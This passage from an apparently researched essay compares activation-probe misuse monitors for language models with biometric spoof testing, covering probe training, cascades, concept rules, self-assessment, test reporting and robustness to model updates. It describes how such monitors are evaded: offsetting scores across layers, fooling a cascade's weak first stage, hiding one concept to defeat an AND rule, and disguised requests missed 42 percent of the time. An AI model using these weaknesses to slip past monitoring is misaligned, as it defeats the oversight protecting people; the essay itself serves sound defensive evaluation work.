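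Cunningham and colleagues solved this with a weighted loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = Σₜ uₜ ℓₜ, with uₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, and zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. The weights uₜ are largest where the probe is most confident of harm. If a harmful exchange has scores of −3, −3, −3 and 4, the last one gets 99.7 percent of the weight, so treating the beginning as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring tokens, so training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm. This is appropriate because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

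Averaging scores over 16 tokens keeps one odd token from causing a flag. This assumes that truly harmful text will keep producing evidence of harm. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. In very long windows, harmless tokens presumably dilute the evidence again. In operation, the system uses a moving average because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

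On recorded jailbreaks, either technique alone improved the probe's performance, and using both improved it most. Running the probe takes no extra computation, since the weighting applies only during training. Using more than about a quarter of the available examples didn't help further.

### Reading one layer or all of them

Google's probes read a single layer from the middle of the model, while Anthropic's reads every layer. In Anthropic's tests, the all-layer probe had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4 percent on recorded jailbreaks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

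Signs of harm may appear at different layers for different requests, in which case a probe on one layer would miss some of them. A linear probe on all layers adds their values into one score, so an attacker can offset high values at some layers with low values at others, without hiding the signs everywhere. Separate probes on each layer that raise a flag if any one fires would prevent this, but cause more false alarms.

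Reading all layers takes little computation. In the example model with 46 layers, the probe's work rises from about 8,000 to 377,000 operations per token, still a tiny fraction of what a text classifier needs. Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, the activations take up about 377 kilobytes for one token and about 7.5 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save and reload them.

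### Pairing a probe with a text classifier

Two monitors are most useful together if they miss different attacks. If each misses 10 percent of attacks and the misses are independent, only 1 percent get past both, but if the monitors always miss the same attacks, 10 percent still do.

Cunningham and colleagues tested which case applied by having a probe and two text classifiers score the same recorded jailbreak attempts, then calculating the Spearman rank correlation between pairs of monitors. The correlation is 1 if two monitors rank the attempts in the same order of suspicion and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated. It was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers, although all three had learned from similar data. A likely reason is that a text classifier has to interpret the text itself, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal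 representation of it. The guarded model is larger, so it may correctly interpret a text that a small classifier misinterprets.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only a little and took more compute. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

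The recorded attacks may also exaggerate how different the monitors are. Red-teamers probably made many of them against systems guarded by text classifiers, as all of Anthropic's earlier systems were. Attacks developed this way would tend to mislead text classifiers in similar ways, making the probe look more independent of them than it is. An attacker facing both a probe and a text classifier would search for inputs that mislead both.

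### When a second monitor adds another way in

The effect of a second monitor depends on the rule for combining the two. The table assumes that each monitor misses 10 percent of attacks and flags 2 percent of harmless inputs, and that their errors are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% |
| Flag if either monitor fires | 1% | 4% |
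| Flag only if both monitors fire | 19% | 0.04% |

Under the "either" rule, the attacker has to get past both monitors. Under the "both" rule, the attacker only has to get past one, so the second monitor gives the attacker another way in. A simple cascade follows the "both" rule, because the second-stage classifier can only flag inputs that the first stage sends to it.

Developers reduce missed attacks by setting a low threshold for the first stage. If the probe in this example missed 1 percent of attacks and sent 5.5 percent of harmless traffic to the second monitor, the cascade would miss 10.9 percent of attacks and flag 0.11 percent of harmless inputs. Its miss rate would be close to that of the second monitor alone, with far fewer false alarms. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5 percent of real traffic, and the complete system would refuse 0.05 percent.

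However, the 1 percent is an average over known attacks. In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that if an attacker can get the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the stronger model. They also found that a cascade could do slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks. They doubted this advantage would last if attackers could easily find inputs that don't trigger the first stage.

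Once Anthropic's probe has escalated an exchange, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A weighted average of the two monitors' scores offers some protection when one monitor is mildly wrong, but a large error in one can outweigh the other's score. For example, an exchange that scores 2 on the probe and −2 on the classifier gets 0.2, but if the classifier's score falls to −3, the total falls to −0.25. In Google's cascade, requests that score above the probe's upper threshold never reach the language model, so fooling the language model can't change the result for those requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide.

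Designers of biometric systems that combine several traits have the same choice. Suppose a bank checks both face and fingerprint, scores each from 0 to 1, and lets a customer in if the average is at least 0.5. An impostor with an excellent fake finger might score 0.95 for the finger and 0.2 for the face. The average is 0.575, so the impostor gets in without disguising their face. If the bank requires at least 0.5 for each trait, the impostor has to fake both, but the bank will also turn away more honest customers with wet fingers or new glasses.

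In LivDet's 2021 results, adding a matcher to one detector let far fewer ScreenSpoof fakes through, but adding a matcher to another detector let many more through, presumably because a good match outweighed the detector's evidence of a fake.

Combining a probe with a classifier clearly saves computation. The earlier study estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 percent more computation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1 percent for the cascade that starts with a probe.

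### Retrained layers and sparse features

Some monitors do more with the activations than add them up. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier that takes the activations from the layer below as input. This classifier adds one layer of computation, and it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needed about a quarter as much computing as the guarded model. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement, which suggests that most of the useful information was already in the activations.

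The evidence on sparse-autoencoder features is mixed. Features worked better than raw activations in Tillman and Mossing's 2025 experiments at OpenAI, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cite other work in which plain linear probes were hard to beat. In that work, features were more useful for finding accidental patterns in the training data, such as a style of wording common among the harmful examples. A developer could use features to find these patterns and still run an ordinary probe.

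Using features also takes more computation. In a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, computing the raw values of half a million features takes 2 × 4,096 × 500,000, or about 4 billion, operations per token. That is half as many as a text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs, so the probe loses much of its computational advantage. A monitor that needs only a few features can skip the others if each feature has a fixed cutoff, but not if it uses TopK, which has to compare them all.

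### Rules over small concepts

A monitor trained on a broad category such as "cybercrime" may learn the topic instead of the harm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, divide harmful behaviour into smaller concepts and write rules about their combinations. Their detector looks for 23 concepts, including "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools". The rule for a scam by a fake tax authority is

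threaten AND taxation

so a conversation about filing a tax return doesn't trigger it. The rule for phishing requires that the model is creating content and that one of three other concepts appears, such as telling someone to click on something. By default, a concept counts as present if the detector finds it anywhere in the conversation.

The researchers trained GAVEL's detector on 300 short examples of each concept and tested it on nine kinds of misuse. With the open model Mistral-7B, it had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained directly on the nine categories had an average AUROC of 0.97 but flagged 7 percent of these harmless conversations, including 35 percent of those related to phishing. GAVEL slowed the model by less than 1 percent. It also worked in Spanish and Mandarin after training on English examples,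 so the concepts don't seem to depend much on particular words.

These results have two weaknesses. The same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so the two may share a style that real misuse lacks. GAVEL also flagged 0.8 percent of ordinary conversations in one public collection and 8.8 percent in another. The higher rate would produce 88,000 false alarms per million conversations, far too many for a large service.

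Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried three fixed attack strategies. These weren't aimed at GAVEL, and most were kinds that cause trouble for monitors that read text. When harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, GPT-4 caught only 12 percent of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL still caught more than 85 percent in every category.

An attack designed for GAVEL would try to complete the harmful task without triggering the concepts. The researchers think this would be hard, because a tax scam without a threat is much less effective. But when a rule joins two concepts with AND, hiding either one is enough to stop the rule from firing, as with a cascade's "both" rule. If the detector finds each concept 95 percent of the time, independently, the rule catches only about 90 percent of cases. The researchers also want organisations to share their rules, which would let attackers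 read them. Whether that matters depends on how hard it is to hide a concept, which they leave to future work.

### Asking the model to assess itself

A developer can also have the guarded model assess conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude then writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, with reasons for its conclusion. The software still has the results of processing the conversation in memory, so Claude doesn't need to read it again.

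This method outputs text and uses no probe, so it isn't an activation monitor. Like a probe, it saves computation mainly by reusing work that the guarded model has already done. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tried something in between, adding a question about biological harm to the prompt and running a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. This probe did about as well as their moving-average probe but needed more computation.

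Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures use another AI system's labels as the reference, so conversations that fooled both systems don't count as misses. Since June, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

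凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news article, puts the extra computation at under 2 percent and reports that the detection rate rose from about 16 percent for the smallest of four models to 96 percent for the largest. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, self-assessment detected these kinds of misuse almost as well as before. This is encouraging because biometric detectors often failed this kind of test, but a large model will already have read about fraud before it is trained to report it.

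Self-assessment did much worse at blocking attacks. 凤凰网 reports that real-time intervention reduced the attack success rate only from 79 to 54 percent, because attackers could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment silently and groups the flags by customer every night. Another possible reason for the weak result is that the same model answers the request and judges it, so an input that misleads Claude about a conversation's purpose may also mislead its assessment.

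### Which designs have faced adaptive attackers?

Most of the comparisons between designs rest on attacks that nobody adapted to them.

| Design | Most demanding test reported | Adapted to the design? |
|---|---|---|
| MultiMax and rolling-window probes | Requests disguised by a language model | Not individually |
| Weighted loss, smoothing, all layers | Recorded jailbreaks | No |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | Bounty with visible refusals | Yes, to the whole system |
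| Retrained last layer | Recorded jailbreaks | No |
| Rules over concepts (GAVEL) | Three fixed strategies | No |
| Self-assessment as a live block | Attackers who saw what was blocked | Yes |

Anthropic's cascade did well in its bounty, while self-assessment did poorly as a live block, but the two tests don't show which design is stronger because they had different attackers, questions and definitions of success. The bounty also didn't measure how much the weighted loss, the extra layers or the text classifier each contributed. To measure that, a tester would have to remove one part at a time and let attackers try afresh against each version. This takes far more work than rerunning recorded attacks, which is probably why nobody has reported doing it.

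Tests on recorded attacks may also favour probes over text classifiers. Some of the attacks in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' tests came from red-teamers who attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the new monitors, which were built on Claude 3 Sonnet models. The researchers caution that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A separate text classifier has its own activations, so an input that changes the guarded model's activations in a way that helps the attacker won't necessarily have the same effect on the classifier's.

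## What would a biometric-style test say about activation monitors?

FIDO's laboratories test a fingerprint reader by measuring how often it misses each kind of attack, and they judge it by the worst result. Judged the same way, the misuse probe that Google's researchers selected for Gemini has a miss rate of 42.46 percent. Its published error from the same tests is 2.64 percent.

### Translating the terms

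Most terms from biometric testing have a close counterpart for activation monitors.

| Biometric test | Activation monitor |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The prompt, including any uploaded files |
| Presentation attack | Harmful text written to get a low score |
| Injection attack | Direct change to the activations |
| Attack species | Attack family, meaning harmful inputs made by one common method |
| APCER | Miss rate for one attack family |
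| BPCER | False positive rate |
| Match with the victim's template | An answer that is still harmful and useful |

The last row is there because an attacker in either field has to do more than fool the detector. Testing a probe alone is like testing a fingerprint detector alone, while Anthropic's bounty came closer to testing the full system.

The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks at the capture device. Applying the same limit to monitors would exclude experiments that change activations directly, as Han and Lee did with image models. Results from such experiments belong in a separate table.

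ISO/IEC also distinguishes a species of fakes from a series. A series consists of copies of one finger made by one method, while a species includes copies of many fingers. For a monitor, 300 versions of one phishing request in the same disguise would be a series. To measure how well the monitor works against the disguise in general, a tester would have to disguise 300 different harmful requests.

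### Re-scoring Google's probe

Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on five sets of attacks. The table treats each set as a family.

| Attack family | Missed | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 431 | 6 to 12% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.03% | 231 | 2 to 6% |
| Attacks over several messages | 26.25% | 259 | 21 to 32% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.41% | 17,108 | Unclear |
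| Disguised requests | 42.46% | 431 | 38 to 47% |

The trial numbers for the short, long and multi-message attacks are those that best fit the published percentages, which don't always match the counts in the paper's appendix. For example, 37 misses out of 431 gives 8.58 percent, but no whole number of misses out of the 918 short attacks listed in the appendix does. The interval for jailbreaks is unclear because the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to the same harmful prompts many times, so the trials aren't independent.

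The probe would exceed FIDO's 7 percent limit on three of the five families, and it would also exceed Android's 40 percent limit for a single species. The comparison is rough because those limits are for devices that lock after a few failed attempts.

The average success rate for published jailbreaks may hide a higher rate for a single method. Each jailbreak on the list is a different method, so it should count as a separate family. Suppose the list has 40 methods, used equally often. If one always fooled the probe and the other 39 never did, the average success rate would be 2.5 percent.

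The published error of 2.64 percent combines misses with false alarms. It appears to come from this formula:

error = (5 × M + 2 × H + 50 × F) / 57

M is the average miss rate over the five attack sets. H is the average false positive rate on two sets of harmless security prompts that resemble attacks, and F is the average false positive rate on two sets of ordinary traffic. For the selected probe, the formula gives (5 × 16.5 + 2 × 9.1 + 50 × 0.97) / 57, or about 2.62 percent. The small difference from the published figure is probably due to rounding, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the formula gives exactly the published 2.04 percent. The equation printed in the paper instead applies the weights to each of the nine sets separately, which would give about 4.2 percent for the probe.

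Each attack set contributes only 1/57 of the total. If the probe had missed every disguised request, its error would have risen to about 3.65 percent, still slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 3.71 percent.

A developer has good reasons to weight errors this way. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. An extra percentage point of false positives then causes about 10,000 times as many errors as an extra percentage point of misses. Giving the false-positive rate only ten times the weight of the miss rate therefore treats one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. That seems reasonable for choosing a design or setting a threshold. But the average counts all five families equally, as if attackers used each one equally often, and an attacker who knows about the 42 percent figure will use disguised requests every time.

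The worst-family rate is misleading on its own. The table shows how it would change the ranking of some of the classifiers Kramár and colleagues tested.

| Classifier | Published error | Worst family missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 20.65% (disguised) | 0.7% | 19.67% |
| Attention probe, alternative version | 2.50% | 22.97% (disguised) | 1.85% | 11.48% |
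| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 2.53% | 32.05% (several messages) | 1.72% | 6.56% |
| Attention probe, selected version | 2.64% | 42.46% (disguised) | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% (long prompts) | 0.2% | 14.75% |
| Attention probe scored with MultiMax | 21.93% | 8.35% (short attacks) | 43.97% | 70.49% |

The last probe has by far the best worst-family rate, but only because it flags so much, like the fingerprint system that let in few fakes but rejected nearly all its honest users. If the tester first excludes any monitor that flags more than 2 percent of ordinary traffic, Gemini 2.5 Flash comes first and the alternative attention probe is a close second. The selected probe comes well behind both, although its published error is almost the same as the alternative probe's.

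### What a full report would contain

The next table sketches a test report for an activation monitor and fills it in, as far as possible, for Google's probe.

| Item | What testers should report | Google's selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Someone seeking help with cyberattacks who gets no feedback from the probe |
| System | Model version, monitor, threshold and numerical settings | Gemini 2.5 Flash with the probe alone |
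| Attack families | How testers made the inputs in each | Five sets, one of them a mixture of published jailbreaks |
| Attack potential | Effort needed to find an attack and to reuse it | Not rated |
| Trials | Number of different harmful requests per family | 231 to 431 for four families |
| Worst-family miss rate | The rate and its margin of error | 42.46%, probably between 38 and 47% |
| False positives | Separate rates for ordinary and lookalike inputs | 0.7 and 1.23% of ordinary prompts, 6.71 and 11.48% of lookalikes |
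| Capability kept | How useful the answers are compared with an unguarded model's | Checked for disguised requests |
| Validity | Changes to the system that require a new test | Not given |

Fixed attack families let a buyer compare two monitors, or a developer compare this month's version with last month's. At least one family should come from testers who adapt their inputs to the monitor being tested. Otherwise the report would have the weakness that Carlini and colleagues found in tests of image classifiers.

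The capability row needs more than a yes or no. To check that a disguise hadn't made a request harmless, Kramár and colleagues had a version of Gemini without safety training answer the original request. Another model then compared that answer with the guarded model's answer to the disguised request. An attack counted as a success only if the guarded model's answer was at least as harmful as the other one.

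This check excludes attacks that defeat their own purpose, but it also excludes partial successes, which a graded score would count. Suppose a monitor misses 40 percent of the attacks in one family, and the resulting answers keep 30 percent of the useful detail. It misses 20 percent in a second family, but those answers keep 90 percent. In 100 attempts with each, the first family would yield the equivalent of 12 full answers and the second 18. Because the family with the highest miss rate may not be the most dangerous, a tester would have to report both the miss rate and the detail kept for each family.

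Attack potential is hard to score for text, since an attacker needs no materials and little equipment. Time is the most practical measure. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Experts did this work, so a test report would also have to record who carried out the attack and with what tools. It would need a date as well, because Anthropic's automated attacker has since done in a day or two what took people weeks.

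### What British guidance asks for

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers evaluating their own safeguards against misuse. A developer should first state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It should then describe its planned safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

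Besides monitors, the process covers safeguards that keep attackers off the service and others that keep the remaining protections working over time. It also calls for outsiders to gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered. AISI recommends sharing the final justification with third parties and sees value in publishing it, with sensitive details removed.

A biometric-style report would supply evidence for the third step, but AISI's summary of the process has no standard list of attack families and no pass mark. Developers can therefore adapt the process to very different risks, but two of them could both follow it and produce results that nobody can compare.

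*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers from AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, comes closer to a measurement. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim is to connect test results to decisions about whether to release a model.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests and records how many each person has got the model to answer after a given amount of work. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). This gives a curve of harmful help against time for each red-teamer.

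Account bans would disrupt this measurement, so red-teamers keep their accounts. Each time the developer would have banned them, it tells them and adds time to their total. A separate group tests how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

An "uplift model" then turns the curves into an estimate of risk. It combines the chance of success after a given amount of work with the amount of work people are willing to do. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of large-scale harm. (The numbers are invented.)

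| | Give up after 1 month | Give up after 6 months | Give up after 2 years | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 90 | 10 | |
| Success rate without the AI model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Success rate with the unguarded model | 2% | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Success rate with the guarded model | 0% | 2% | 12% | 3.0 |

The guarded model adds 1.1 expected successes a year, compared with 28.1 for the unguarded one. The safeguards can achieve this reduction even if a patient attacker eventually gets past them, because most people give up first. A worst-family miss rate can't show this because it leaves out how long an attack takes to find and how many people would make the effort.

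However, the model depends on experts' guesses about how many people would try and how soon they would give up. It also assumes that red team members are on average more competent than the attackers, whom Clymer and colleagues take to be novices with less than $30,000 to spend. That assumption is harder to defend now that automated systems can outdo human red-teamers, because a novice could use such a system to search for attacks more skillfully.

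The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and uses the results to update its forecast of the risk a month ahead. It has to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access before the risk exceeds a set limit.

In October 2026, AISI was still working on how to set common practices. That month, it published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them.

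### Why results expire after a model update

ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to a biometric system's hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. An activation monitor depends on a model that its developer may change every few weeks. Each change can shift the activations so that the probe's direction no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested linear probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained the probes on the original models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

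Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others were fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, here using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In the table, a large drop means that a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and an unusable probe is one whose AUROC was below 0.70 after the update.

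| Update | Comparisons | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Large drops were most common for the personal information probes, occurring in 57 percent of comparisons, and least common for the refusal probes, at 8 percent. The harmfulness probes had large drops in 36 percent. Their AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update could easily overlook this loss.

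New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. So the models' activations usually still differed between the two kinds of prompt, but along a somewhat different direction.

This suggests a repair that needs no new labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. In a further test, 111 of 216 comparisons needed repair, and the mapping was enough for all of them. The repaired harmfulness probes had an AUROC of about 0.955, compared with 0.951 before the update.

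Duan could also predict fairly well which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before testing the updated model. That would help a developer decide which monitors to check first, but the developer would still need to check them.

The study covers two small models, and its main results are for probes that read only the last token of the prompt. In a small check with 12 comparisons, AUROC fell by about 0.08 for probes that read the answer, compared with 0.03 for probes that read the prompt. The study used ordinary prompts, not attacks. A repaired probe may regain its old AUROC and still be weak against attacks it used to catch, so a developer would have to test it against the attack families again.

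### Can rounding errors change the result?

Even an unchanged model doesn't always produce the same activations for the same text. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A busy service processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers.

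Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then varied the batch size and the number format. To measure the effect, Khatri compared each probe's decisions on the same examples in two runs. The table shows how often the decisions differed.

| What the probe reads | All examples | Both runs wrote the same words | The runs wrote different words |
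|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the answer | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token of the answer | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th token of the answer | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

(Khatri compared the words only at the start of the answer and at these three later tokens.)

Rounding has little direct effect on the probes. In the less precise of the two short number formats, changing the batch size shifted the activations by about 1 percent of their length, in no consistent direction. In the earlier example, a random shift crossed the threshold only if it was more than three times as long as the activation.

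Rounding differences change the model's text more easily than they change the probe's reading of it. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then develops differently. In the same format, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in a quarter of cases.

Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.76 percent of decisions changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual decisions agree between runs.

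This noise should matter very little for Google's probe, which reads only the prompt. A monitor that also reads the answer may flag an attack in one run and miss it in the next, so testers should repeat each attack several times and record the numerical settings. The size of the effect on safety monitors is uncertain, because Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages. Misuse is harder to classify and developers set strict thresholds for it, so more inputs probably lie close enough to the threshold for rounding to change the result.

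Together, the two studies suggest that fine-tuning should trigger a new test, while quantisation or a change of number format may need only a spot check. Updates to the monitor also call for retesting. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks, so a test that takes weeks would be out of date before it ended. A practical compromise would be to rerun recorded attacks after every update and repeat the adaptive test after larger changes.

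### Where the comparison with biometrics fails

Anyone can copy a successful prompt for free, unlike a fake finger, which copies one person's print and wears out. The one successful attack on Anthropic's cascade with a probe took 30 hours to develop. If 1,000 people had shared it, the development time would have been less than two minutes per person. Clymer and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if applying it to a new question is automatic or trivially easy.

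A miss rate also means something different when attacks can be copied. FIDO's limit of 7 percent makes some sense for a fingerprint reader because an attacker with a new fake doesn't know whether it will work. If a monitor misses 7 of 100 prompts, attackers can discard the 93 that failed and share the other seven. A probe that reads only the prompt will nearly always give the same result for the same prompt, so those seven should keep working until the developer changes something.

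However, the developer can repair the monitor for every user with one update, whereas a weak fingerprint sensor may remain in millions of phones. A widely shared attack is also easier to discover. The hypothetical developer in the safety case watches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, and buys one if its price falls below what a novice might pay. That price would be a useful measure of attack potential because it reflects both how hard the attack was to invent and how easy it is to obtain.

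Another difference is that a biometrics laboratory knows which of its test fingers are live, but the harmfulness of a request can depend on who is asking and why. If an engineer and a thief type the same question in otherwise identical conversations, the model computes the same activations for both, apart from rounding. Any activation monitor will therefore be unable to tell them apart and will be wrong about one of them.

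Mistakes in the labels have a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of their classifiers' errors. If 5 percent of the prompts labelled harmful were harmless, a perfect monitor would seem to miss 5 percent of attacks. If the test allowed only a low miss rate, whether a monitor passed would then depend partly on the labels. For readers to interpret the results, testers would have to publish their labelling rules and how often independent experts agreed on the labels.

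Neither field has a complete list of attacks, but biometric testers can define a species of attack by its material and recipe. Text attacks have no such natural units. Google's five sets include one defined by the kind of disguise, one by prompt length and one by the number of messages, and a single attack could fit all three. The result depends on where testers draw the boundaries. Suppose a monitor misses 80 percent of requests disguised as fiction and 4 percent of those disguised as homework. If the two groups are the same size, the worst-family miss rate is 80 percent when they count as separate families and 42 percent when they are pooled into one. A developer could therefore improve its score without improving its monitor, unless someone else chose the families before the test.
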